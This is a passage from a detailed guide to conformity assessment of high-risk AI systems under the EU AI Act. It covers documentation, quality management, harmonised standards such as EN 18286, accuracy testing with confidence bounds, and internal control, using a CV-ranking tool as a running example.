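- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups and specifications for input data
- human oversight measures
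- the hardware, maintenance and updates the system needs
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

The instructions also describe the limits of the evidence. If the company tested its tool only on applications in German and the instructions don't mention this, an employer could use it on applications in Polish without knowing that it hadn't been tested on them. But a warning does not excuse a fault that the provider could have removed through design, because Article 9 puts design before warnings.

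Logs are unusual among these documents because none from real use exist at the first assessment. An assessor can examine only the logging function and the records it produced during tests. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its daily operation.

The Act specifies log entries only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out what to record. For the recruitment tool, a log of crashes and server load would be inadequate because it wouldn't show which version ranked an applicant or what information that version used.

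### The quality management system

Article 17(1)(a) to (m) lists thirteen elements that the provider must set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. The next table groups them, and its last column again uses the recruitment company as the example.

| Elements | What the provider writes down | What it supports | What would make it inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | How it will handle conformity assessment and modifications | Article 43 | No rule for deciding when an update needs a new assessment |
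| (b)–(d) Design, development and testing | Methods of design control and quality assurance, and the timing of tests | Articles 9 and 15 | Nobody has the power to stop a release after a failed test |
| (e) Technical specifications | The standards it will use, and its approach where they fall short | Articles 8 to 15 | A reference to "industry best practice" |
| (f) Data management | Procedures from collection to retention | Article 10 | Rules on storage and privacy, but none on whether the data represent applicants |
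| (g) Risk management | The process required by Article 9 | Article 9 | A process that ends at launch |
| (h)–(i) Monitoring and incidents | How it collects data from use and reports serious incidents | Articles 72 and 73 | No route by which employers' complaints reach the engineers |
| (j)–(k) Communication and records | Contacts with authorities, notified bodies and customers; record-keeping | Articles 11 and 18 | Several versions of a procedure, with no sign of which one applies |
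| (l)–(m) Resources and accountability | Staff, supplies and the responsibilities of management | All the requirements | Duties that belong to a department but to no named role |

Banks and other financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial law can meet most of Article 17 by fulfilling those duties. They must still meet its requirements on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

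### Information from suppliers

Few providers build every part of a system themselves. If the recruitment company bases its tool on another firm's language model, it can document its own fine-tuning and tests, but it may know little about the model's original training data. Annex IV allows for this by requiring the provider to describe how it used, integrated or modified third-party systems, but the finished tool must still meet the same essential requirements.

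Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment explicitly names suppliers of AI models alongside suppliers of tools, services and components. Suppliers that make components other than general-purpose AI models publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt.

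The agreement's usefulness depends on its terms, and a start-up may have little power to negotiate them with a large model developer. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them certain information about a model's capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. If the provider still lacks information it needs, it can run more tests of its own or change supplier.

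A different rule applies when a company turns someone else's product into a high-risk system. Suppose a software reseller takes a general writing assistant and markets it for ranking job applicants. The reseller becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate, and the European Parliament and Council have now spelled out what that includes, where relevant:

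- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider doesn't have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The reseller would then bear the full burden of proving conformity, with no right to the original provider's evidence. The reseller should check the product's terms before it starts, since it may have no lawful way to complete the technical file later.

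### Simplified documents for smaller firms

The amendment lets more firms prepare simpler documents. Small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff and within certain financial limits) and "small mid-caps" (a newer EU category for firms with fewer than 750 staff) may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission must produce this form, and notified bodies must accept it. Firms that choose the simplified route must use the Commission's form, so the option is of no practical use until the form is published. The amendment sets no deadline for publishing it.

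Small and medium-sized enterprises may also simplify certain elements of the quality management system required by Article 17, provided they have no partner or linked companies. Previously, only microenterprises could do this. Small mid-caps cannot, although Article 17(2) lets all providers scale their procedures to their size.

These rules reduce the amount of writing but not the standard of proof. A ten-person company whose tool ranks thousands of applicants still has to show that its data are representative. It may find a short form harder to use well, because the form can't show how much evidence is enough.

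### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

EN 18286:2026 gives more detailed guidance on Article 17. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, wrote it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard applies to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

Three specialists at BSI, a British standards and certification company, divide EN 18286 into two layers in their webinar *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 deal with the organisation, including management responsibility, planning, staff competence and improvement. Clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system's design, testing, data management, documentation, monitoring and incident reporting. A provider therefore keeps common procedures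 across its systems but has to provide evidence for each one.

EN 18286 defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. This differs from ordinary quality management, where the word refers to how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A CV-ranking tool that employers like could therefore be of poor quality under the standard because of how it treats applicants. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. It also makes clear that a medical device company can build the new requirements into its existing quality system.

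CEN-CENELEC put that draft out for comment in October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the draft was adopted on 12 July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

EN 18286, published by CEN-CENELEC, gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1). That sentence requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system enters the market and keep it up to date. The next subparagraph, which the presumption does not cover, requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance and include all the contents of Annex IV. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore presume that it has a process for producing the documentation on time, but it still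 has to show that the documentation meets these further requirements.

Article 17(1) requires the quality management system to include the risk management process described in Article 9, but following EN 18286 likewise creates no presumption that the process meets Article 9 itself.

For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the Act provides a presumption of conformity only for the essential requirements in Section 2, while Article 17 belongs to Section 3. The European Commission kept to this narrower scope when it requested the standards, referring to Articles 9 to 15. But the 2026 amendment added a passage to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislature evidently assumes that standards can cover Article 17. Authorities will probably apply the rule that way, though the drafting leaves some room for dispute.

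### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold certificates for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A provider with either certificate has already done some of the work the assessment requires. Naderi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap heavily on management responsibility, planning, support, documented information and performance evaluation.

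ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap least with Article 17 in its requirements for individual systems and for dealing with the authorities. According to the comparison, neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. ISO 9001 covers design and testing in general terms. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for AI data, but a company can choose which controls to apply.

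This is BSI's own evaluation, and BSI sells training and certification. The presenters also wrongly state, on a slide advertising BSI's testing service, that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. The comparison of the standards is more reliable because it largely follows from the purpose of each standard.

A certificate for either ISO standard concerns the organisation's management system. Suppose the recruitment company has identified age bias as a risk, assigned someone to manage it and reviewed progress every quarter. An auditor could reasonably find that its management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, even if the current version of the tool still ranks older applicants unfairly. Neither standard creates a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission has not published either standard's reference for that purpose.

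Certification to EN 18286 would be more relevant, but Naderi and colleagues stress that the standard is not a procedure for assessing a product. The presumption of conformity also depends on following the standard, so a provider can benefit from it without a certificate. An authority could still challenge a certified provider if it found that the provider was ignoring its own procedures.

### The other standards and common specifications

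EN 18286 is meant to connect a family of more specific standards, which JTC 21 is still developing. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Related articles | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17(1) and part of 11(1) | Since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Not yet |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | 10 | Not yet |
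| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Not yet |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | Not yet |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Not yet |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Not yet |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | 43 | Not yet |

Unlike the others, the last standard concerns how to carry out an assessment. It could make assessors more consistent, but a provider would still need the other standards, or its own methods, to establish what the system must achieve. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report that explains how the standards fit together. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that report does not provide any presumption of conformity.

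Work on the standards is late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed it up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). EN 18286 then took about a year to go from public comment to the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft released for comment in December 2026 would gain legal effect just as the rules for Annex III systems start to apply, in December 2027. Providers would have almost no time to redesign their systems around it, so most will have to develop their own methods first and compare them with the standard later.

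In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the EU's AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because the standards will settle questions that the legislature left open, such as how a provider should measure bias.

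Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may write common specifications itself if the standards organisations reject its request for a standard, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if no reference to a suitable standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear within a reasonable period.

Providers have less freedom to depart from common specifications than from harmonised standards, because a provider that does not follow the specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

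## Turning legal requirements into checks and test results

Before anyone can test a system against a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy", someone has to turn it into a question with a definite answer. While there are no standards for the essential requirements, each provider has to do this itself.

Suppose the recruitment company's tool marks each application as suitable or unsuitable for a job, and the company claims that at least 90% of these marks are correct. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to include a figure of this kind. The table shows the steps from the accuracy requirement in the law to a finding.

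| Link | What it is | The recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A sentence of the Act | Article 15(1): the system achieves "an appropriate level of accuracy" |
| Sub-requirement | One part of the requirement, applied to this system | The tool marks applications correctly for the jobs, countries and applicants in its intended purpose |
| Check | The activity that examines this part | Run the release version on 1,000 new applications and compare its marks with a panel's |
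| Acceptance criterion | The result that will count as good enough | The test supports at least 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, overall and for each named group |
| Evidence | What the check leaves behind | Test plan, description of the data, logs and a signed report |
| Finding | The evidence compared with the criterion | Met overall, but not for applicants over 55 |

The provider decides how to get from a legal requirement to test evidence, and an assessor has to examine those decisions as closely as the test score. If the provider reports 92% accuracy but never set a criterion for judging that figure, the assessor cannot reach a finding.

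Most requirements need more than one chain. Article 15(1) also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, which a single test before release cannot show. The company could add a second check, such as repeating the test every quarter on recent applications. Combining the findings on different requirements is a separate step.

### From 11 requirements to 66 checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) works out the first three links for high-risk systems in general. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 high-level requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities.

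Seven of the 11 headings come from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The researchers added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which the guidelines cover only in part. They then split each heading into duties that the Act states or that they could reasonably derive from it. For each duty, they looked for an established way to check it, mainly in ISO/IEC standards, data protection law and an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors. When these sources gave no technical procedure, they turned to research papers.

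They sorted the activities into *controls*, which examine a procedure, a safeguard or a record, and *tests*, which measure how the system behaves. Their tables list 53 controls and 13 tests.

| Requirement | Sub-requirements | Controls | Tests | Example of an activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 7 | 0 | Confirm that a person can take control at any time |
| Technical robustness and safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | Stress testing with extreme loads |
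| Privacy and data governance | 5 | 8 | 1 | Confirm that logs record each change to the data |
| Transparency | 4 | 6 | 2 | Verify that the system explains individual outputs |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 4 | 3 | 2 | Verify the use of fairness metrics across protected groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 1 | Track energy use |
| Accountability | 4 | 5 | 0 | Confirm who is responsible for each activity |
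| Quality management | 4 | 4 | 0 | Carry out periodic internal audits |
| Risk management | 9 | 8 | 1 | Set up a plan for monitoring after sale |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 4 | 1 | Document where the data came from |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 4 | 0 | Keep a history of model versions |

They also sorted the activities by target, and many have more than one. Forty-five target processes, 25 target the final product, 17 target data and only 9 target the model.

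The Act regulates procedures heavily, so controls were bound to outnumber tests, but this leaves gaps. For example, human oversight has seven controls and no test, so an assessor could confirm that recruiters have an override button without learning whether they ever notice a mistake. The company could easily test this by slipping 50 wrong marks into the recruiters' ordinary work and counting how many they correct.

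Some of the 13 tests also only check whether somebody else has done the testing. For resistance to attacks, the activity is to examine whether adversarial testing takes place. The only activity listed under accuracy and uncertainty concerns calibration, meaning whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A tool that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate to be useful to most employers. Another activity, under technical documentation, has the provider compile its performance results, but none involves judging whether the performance is good enough.

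In other places the mapping goes beyond the law. For example, it includes an independent ethics committee or officer, which Articles 8 to 15 do not require, so a provider does not fail the assessment for lacking one.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system they are analysing with Scania, a Swedish vehicle maker. The system monitors traffic on a vehicle's internal network and flags patterns that suggest a cyberattack. Some entries in their results describe finished work. The team ran baseline models under heavy simulated traffic, tested the system with synthetic attacks, and used a technique called SHAP to estimate which inputs led to an alert. Other entries are instructions for later work, such as adding a fallback mode or reporting the detection rate.

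The results contain no scores, thresholds or verdicts. They show that engineers can use the mapping to organise their evidence, but not whether the system would pass. Vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, so Article 43 would not govern this system's assessment.

The researchers describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and they expect different sectors to divide the requirements differently. The mapping does not go as far as setting an acceptance criterion, the step where most of the difficult judgements begin.

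### Who sets the thresholds

The Act gives no numbers because the New Legislative Framework leaves technical detail to standards. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach has worked for many ordinary products but is harder to apply to accuracy, because the right level depends on the task and on which errors people will accept.

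"Accuracy" also has a wider meaning in the Act than in machine learning, where it is the share of outputs that are correct. When the Commission requested standards, it defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The recruitment company's 90% is therefore one possible measure of the accuracy that Article 15 requires, and the company has to show that it is suitable.

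In practice the provider sets the threshold, because the European Commission's *Article 9* requires it to define thresholds before testing. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties accuracy to the state of the art, so if comparable tools reach 95%, a provider that chooses 90% will need a good reason. A notified body or a market surveillance authority can reject the provider's choice, and a court may make the final decision.

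Standards will probably not change much of this. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, should cover how to choose and validate metrics and what to document. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it not to set acceptable error rates, because standards bodies rarely settle such questions and experts disagree on the answers. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the researchers could not find out whether any were being prepared.

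CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, proposes separate metrics and thresholds for each area of use. It also suggests shared test sets, whose owners would update them regularly so that developers could not tune their systems to the tests. The approach would make competing products comparable, but CERRE concedes that it would also add complexity and could lead sectors to apply the same law differently.

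### What counts as a correct answer

The company must decide what counts as a correct output before it can measure how often its tool is correct. CERRE contrasts hiring with medicine, where a later diagnosis or a patient's recovery often shows whether an output was correct. In hiring, nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and people disagree about what makes a good hire.

The company could ask three experienced recruiters to judge each test application against written criteria for the job, without seeing the tool's mark, and count the majority view as correct. Its 90% would then mean 90% agreement with such a panel. That is a reasonable definition if the company states it openly. But if the recruiters share a prejudice against career breaks, a tool with the same prejudice will score well, and more testing will not fix this.

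Overall accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the panel judges 100 of 1,000 applicants suitable, and two versions of the tool each make 80 mistakes.

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants marked unsuitable | 60 | 10 |
| Unsuitable applicants marked suitable | 20 | 70 |
| Accuracy (share of all marks that are correct) | 92% | 92% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants the tool finds) | 40% | 90% |
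| Precision (share of its "suitable" marks that are correct) | 67% | 56% |

Version A rejects most of the people it should find, while Version B gives recruiters some extra reading, but an assessor who saw only the accuracy figure could not tell the two apart. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app with a reported accuracy of 99.8% at detecting melanoma. This skin cancer is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

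A provider can give one kind of error more weight, for example by counting a missed melanoma as 50 false alarms. But any such factor assigns a number to harms such as illness or a lost job, and some philosophers doubt that such harms can be compared at all. Combined scores such as F1, which merges precision and recall into one number, also weight errors, but less visibly. Some researchers therefore favour reporting the metrics separately and giving the reasons for preferring one error to another. *Annex IV* of the EU AI Act requires providers to justify their metrics, but does not explicitly require separate figures for each kind of error.

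### Choosing the test data

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to be representative, to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned, and to reflect the specific setting in which customers will use the system. These requirements apply to test data even when the system is not trained on data.

The same system can score differently on a different mix of cases. In the example above, 10% of applicants were suitable. If 30% of applicants for another job are suitable, and each version keeps the same error rates for suitable and unsuitable people, version A's accuracy falls from 92% to about 80%, while version B's stays at about 92%. The company should therefore state the mix it tested and compare it with the mix its customers are likely to see.

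Developers usually split their data into training and test sets by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or age, the same in both sets. Matching the proportions gets harder with each added characteristic. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of people over 55 but hardly any women over 55, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination against such combined groups may then go unnoticed.

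Another problem arises when one person appears in the data several times. The melanoma researchers' example is a patient with many photographs, and the equivalent in recruitment is someone who applied for six jobs. If four of those applications are in the training data and two are in the test data, the tool is being tested on someone whose data it was trained on. Its score will then be too high, so it is safer to divide the data by person.

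To compare groups, the company must know who belongs to each one, which is awkward for sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. Article 10(5) of the Act used to allow providers to process such data to detect bias. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and replaced references to it with references to a new Article 4a.

### Deciding what is good enough

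A natural first step is to compare the system with the people who do the job now. This doesn't settle whether the benchmark should be the average person or the best, or whether the system must outperform them on every metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the system's role. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. Lower performance may be enough if it only supports a family doctor who would otherwise rely on their own eyes.

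Similarly, a recruitment tool that suggests an order for reading applications can acceptably make more mistakes if a person reads them all than a tool whose rejections nobody reviews. The company should also measure how often its recruiters agree with each other. If two recruiters give the same mark only 85% of the time, a tool that agrees with the panel 90% of the time is doing well, and a claim of 99% would be suspicious.

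When a system does something new, there is no existing performance to compare it with, so the provider has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable and explain that judgement in its risk management records.

### Testing the 90% claim

The company's panel has now judged 1,000 applications that the tool had not processed before the test. The tool's mark is correct in 920 of them, or 92%. This is above 90%, but another sample of 1,000 applications would give a slightly different result, so the assessor needs to know how low the true accuracy could plausibly be.

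A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound answers this. The method behind it gives a bound above the true accuracy in only about 5% of tests. For reasonably large samples, the normal approximation is:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct cases and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.92 and n = 1,000, the square root is about 0.0086, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 0.014. The bound is about 90.6%, so the test supports the claim.

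Of the 1,000 applicants, 100 are over 55, and the tool is right about 92 of them, which is again 92%. But with only 100 cases, the square root is about 0.027, the margin grows to 0.045, and the bound falls to about 87.5%. The test therefore does not support a claim of at least 90% accuracy for this group.

Exact methods, which use the binomial distribution instead of approximating it, give slightly lower bounds of about 90.4% overall and 86.0% for the over-55s. Both methods lead to the same findings here, but they can differ when a bound is close to the threshold. In a group of 100, the claim would pass with 94 correct cases under the approximation but would need 96 under an exact method. The company should name its method and confidence level in the test plan, since the Act specifies neither.

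The tool's true accuracy for older applicants might be 93% or 88%, and 100 cases are too few to tell which, so the result does not show that the tool treats them worse. The assessor should record that the company has not demonstrated the claim for this group and ask for more evidence.

The obvious request is for a larger sample of applicants over 55, chosen and judged in the same way. If the tool kept scoring 92%, about 500 cases would be enough for the bound to pass 90% under the approximation, and about 650 under an exact method. But a tool with a true accuracy of 92% could score lower on the sample by chance, so the company needs roughly 1,300 cases to have a four-in-five chance of passing. It must fix the number beforehand, because adding cases until the bound passes 90% would make passing by chance more likely than the 95% confidence level allows.

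The assessor should also ask what the eight errors were. It would be more worrying if the tool had rejected eight suitable people than if it had let through eight unsuitable ones. Such rejections might also point to a cause the company can fix, such as the tool penalising long careers.

Alternatively, the company could lower its claim and declare at least 86% for applicants over 55 in the instructions for use. That claim would be true, but the company would still have to show that 86% is an appropriate level for people who may lose a job opportunity.

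All these figures require independent cases, so 100 applications from 20 people provide less evidence than 100 independent ones. The 5% risk applies to each group separately. If the company tested ten groups on separate samples, and each group's true accuracy was exactly 90%, the chance that at least one would wrongly pass is about 40%. An assessor who sees a good result for a single group should ask how many others the company tested.

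### Fairness and explainability

Equal accuracy across groups does not guarantee equal treatment, since the errors in one group may all be rejections of suitable people. Measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose the panel finds 20% of the men and 10% of the women suitable. A tool that always agreed with the panel would find all the suitable people in both groups, which meets one common measure of fairness, but it would select men at twice the rate of women, which fails another. The company has to choose a measure and justify it, and here it should also ask whether the panel's judgements were fair.

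Explainability is harder to turn into a number. Many systems use a second, simpler model to explain the outputs of the first, and CERRE warns that such explanations can be plausible but inaccurate. A provider can test them in part. For example, if an explanation attributes the outcome to a missing certificate, the provider can add the certificate to the application and see whether the mark changes. Many such trials would give a score for how far recruiters can trust the explanations, but would not measure whether recruiters understand them.

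Von Zahn and colleagues designed software to help with conformity assessments in *Navigating AI Conformity* (2025). They interviewed experts, drew up design principles, built a prototype and discussed it with five focus groups. The prototype partly automates the assessment of fairness, explainability and performance. It is also meant to help an AI system's owners discuss the results with outsiders such as regulators.

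The tool shows fairness and explainability next to performance, so that users can see how much improving one worsens another, and lets them explore the effects of changes. It also condenses results into simple quality labels. Managers may find these helpful, but a label hides the choice of metric, as a combined score does. One expert worried that an auditor might interpret explainability differently from the company, which software cannot prevent.

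In a short survey, participants in two of the focus groups rated the design principles at 2.6 out of 3 for necessity and 2.3 for how well the prototype fulfilled them. These opinions give some reason to think that people would use such a tool, but the study did not test whether assessors reach more accurate findings with it. Software can calculate ten fairness measures in seconds, but someone must first decide which ones the system has to pass.

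### How tests go wrong

A large test gives false confidence if its data differ from real use. Suppose all 1,000 test applications were in German, but a fifth of the applications customers receive are in Polish, and the tool is right about only 75% of the Polish ones. If it is still right about 92% of the German ones, its accuracy in use is 88.6%, below the claimed accuracy, even though the test report is correct. The data can also be too old, or too clean if the company tested neat digital files but employers upload scans. An assessor can catch much of this mismatch by comparing the description of the test data with the intended purpose line by line.

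Another failure is to set the threshold after seeing the result. Comparing the dates on the plan and the report may reveal this, but it won't reveal subtler versions, such as when a developer calculates six metrics and reports the best, or tries many versions of a system on the same test data.

If 20 versions all had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were unrelated, the best of them would typically score almost 92% on 1,000 cases by luck alone. The lower confidence bound on its accuracy would then be above 90%. To avoid this, developers should keep a final test set that they do not touch until they have chosen a version. Assessors should check the test logs to see how often the company has used its test data.

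Assessors can also end up checking documents instead of how the system behaves. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, contains yes/no checks such as whether a provider has documented its system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its tool were right half the time. Assessors can use such checks to find missing documents quickly, but not to establish that the system works.

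The assessor of the recruitment tool could draw 50 applications at random from the test log, run them through the version the company intends to sell, and compare the marks with those in the report. If they differ, the report may describe another version. The assessor could then change details of the applications that should not matter, such as the first name or file format, and check whether the marks stay the same. A notified body can run its own tests in certain circumstances, but a company that assesses itself has to assign this work to someone who is free to report a bad result.

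## The provider's own assessment under internal control

Annex VI of the AI Act sets out internal control, the procedure for most Annex III systems, in three steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and checks that this documentation matches how its staff built the system and will monitor it. The annex doesn't specify who does this work, how many records they examine or what they write down. The table shows one workable way to fill in those details.

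| Step | Inputs | Work | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (point 2) | Article 17, the written procedures and examples of their use | Compare the procedures with each of the thirteen elements, then check whether staff follow them | A finding for each element, naming the examples examined |
| Technical documentation (point 3) | Articles 8 to 15, the technical file and its test reports | Decide, requirement by requirement, whether the evidence shows compliance | A finding for each requirement, with reasons and page references |
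| Consistency (point 4) | The file, the code history, training records and the monitoring plan | Compare the file with what staff did and with the monitoring they have set up | A list of differences and what the company did about each |

### Step 1: the quality management system

Point 2 of the annex refers to the "established" quality management system, which could mean merely that the written procedures exist. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German technology organisation that sells consulting in this field, includes a check that the provider has put the system into effect. This is the better reading of "established", since Article 17 requires a system that "ensures compliance", and written procedures cannot do that unless the provider follows them.

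The recruitment company's assessor could pick three recent releases of the CV-ranking tool and check each one against the procedures. The checks would include whether someone approved the test plan before the tests began and who decided what to do when a test failed. This step usually goes wrong when the assessor matches thirteen headings to thirteen documents without opening a release record.

The quality management standard EN 18286 helps mainly with this step. A provider with five high-risk systems must repeat the step for each one, but it can presumably reuse its earlier findings if it confirms that the procedures haven't changed and that the new system's team followed them.

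### Step 2: the technical documentation

In the second step, the provider decides whether the system complies with the essential requirements. Under point 3, the provider does this by examining the information in the technical file and is not separately required to run new tests. The result therefore depends on the tests that the developers chose to run and report, unless the assessor repeats some of them.

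People who wrote the file are poor judges of what is missing from it. An engineer who remembers removing duplicate applications will read "we cleaned the data" as a full account, while an outsider would ask what the team removed and how. One remedy is to ask a colleague who has never worked on the tool to explain, from the file alone, why the tool meets each requirement, and to treat every question they have to ask a developer as a gap in the file.

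Point 3 covers only the "relevant" essential requirements, so the provider may set aside a requirement that cannot apply to its system. The provider should write down why, because otherwise it could omit an inconvenient requirement without any record of the omission.

### Step 3: consistency with what happened

For the third step, the assessor needs evidence from outside the file. Suppose that, according to the file, the company stopped using postcodes in March, but the training script for the release version still reads them. The test scores may be accurate, but the file describes a different system from the one being released.

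The company can remove the mismatch by retraining the tool without postcodes or by correcting the file. Correcting the file is quicker, and legitimate if the file was wrong. But the assessor based the findings in step 2 on the old description, including its account of ethnic bias. If the company corrects the file without having those findings reviewed, its documents will match the code but it won't have a valid judgement.

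The monitoring half of this step is harder because, at the first assessment, there has been no real use to monitor. The assessor can still check whether the plan could work. For example, if the plan includes quarterly accuracy figures, the provider can't calculate them unless its contracts or software give it access to recruiters' final decisions. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, the Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

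### What the annex does not require

A provider using internal control needs no outside assessor, receives no certificate and faces no repeated external audits.

Annex VI doesn't require an assessment report either, and Article 18 doesn't list one among the documents a provider must keep for ten years. The company could in theory complete all three steps, sign the declaration and keep no separate account of its reasoning. That would be unwise, because Article 16 obliges it to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, and by then the people who made the judgement may have left.

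The draft standard prEN 18285 may fill some of these gaps. According to VDE, it covers assessment phases, the types of evidence for each requirement, the depth of auditing and sampling, and report templates. It is mainly meant to help notified bodies, but a provider could use the same structure. The Commission can also update Annex VI through a delegated act, but only in light of technical progress.

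### Separating those who build from those who judge

Annex VI sets no independence rules for the people who carry out the provider's assessment, so the lead developer of the recruitment tool could lawfully assess it alone. Article 31 of the Act does set such rules for notified bodies. Their assessors and top managers may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement.

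A provider can borrow part of the stricter rule. The recruitment company could appoint an assessor who:

- did not build the tool and does not report to the person responsible for its launch
- chooses which releases, records and test cases to examine
- earns no bonus that depends on the release date
- can send a negative finding straight to senior management, which must answer it in writing

These rules would fit in the framework that Article 17(1)(m) already requires, which sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. They make it harder for one person to overlook a bad result unnoticed, but the assessor is still not independent of the company, whose income depends on selling the tool.

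In a firm of ten people, almost everyone may have worked on the product. The firm could hire an outsider for a few days to challenge the assessment's findings, or exchange assessors with another small firm under a confidentiality agreement. The provider would remain legally responsible even if the outsider approved the findings. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in its non-binding guide that conformity assessment remains the provider's responsibility even if another company designs or produces the system.

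### What others may later demand to see

Some outside parties check the provider's work before the system goes on sale. If the provider is based outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU must verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and carried out an appropriate procedure. An importer has a similar duty. Both mainly establish that an assessment took place. Because there is no certificate, they have little evidence beyond the provider's own documents.

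Authorities can go much further, as the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's copy shows.

| What they can obtain | Who can obtain it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything needed to demonstrate conformity | Any competent authority | A reasoned request |
| Logs under the provider's control | Any competent authority | A reasoned request |
| Full documentation and the training, validation and test data, if necessary by remote access | Market surveillance authority | Relevant to its tasks and limited to what they require |
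| Source code | Market surveillance authority | The code is necessary to assess conformity, and checks based on the data and documentation have failed or are exhausted |
| A technical test of the system | A body protecting fundamental rights, through the market surveillance authority | The documents cannot settle whether someone has broken fundamental rights law |
| Explanations of how the system works | AI Office | It supervises that system |

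Data sets matter most when a provider plans its assessment. Article 18 does not list them among the documents a provider must keep for ten years, but an authority may want to rerun the test behind a claim such as 90% accuracy. The provider should therefore keep an unchanged copy of its test set for as long as data protection law allows, together with the exact version of the system it tested.

Anyone, including an applicant whom the tool has rejected, can trigger an inquiry by complaining to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account but does not have to investigate each one. A missing technical file is a breach even if the tool has harmed no one.

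### capAI, a procedure from before the Act was final

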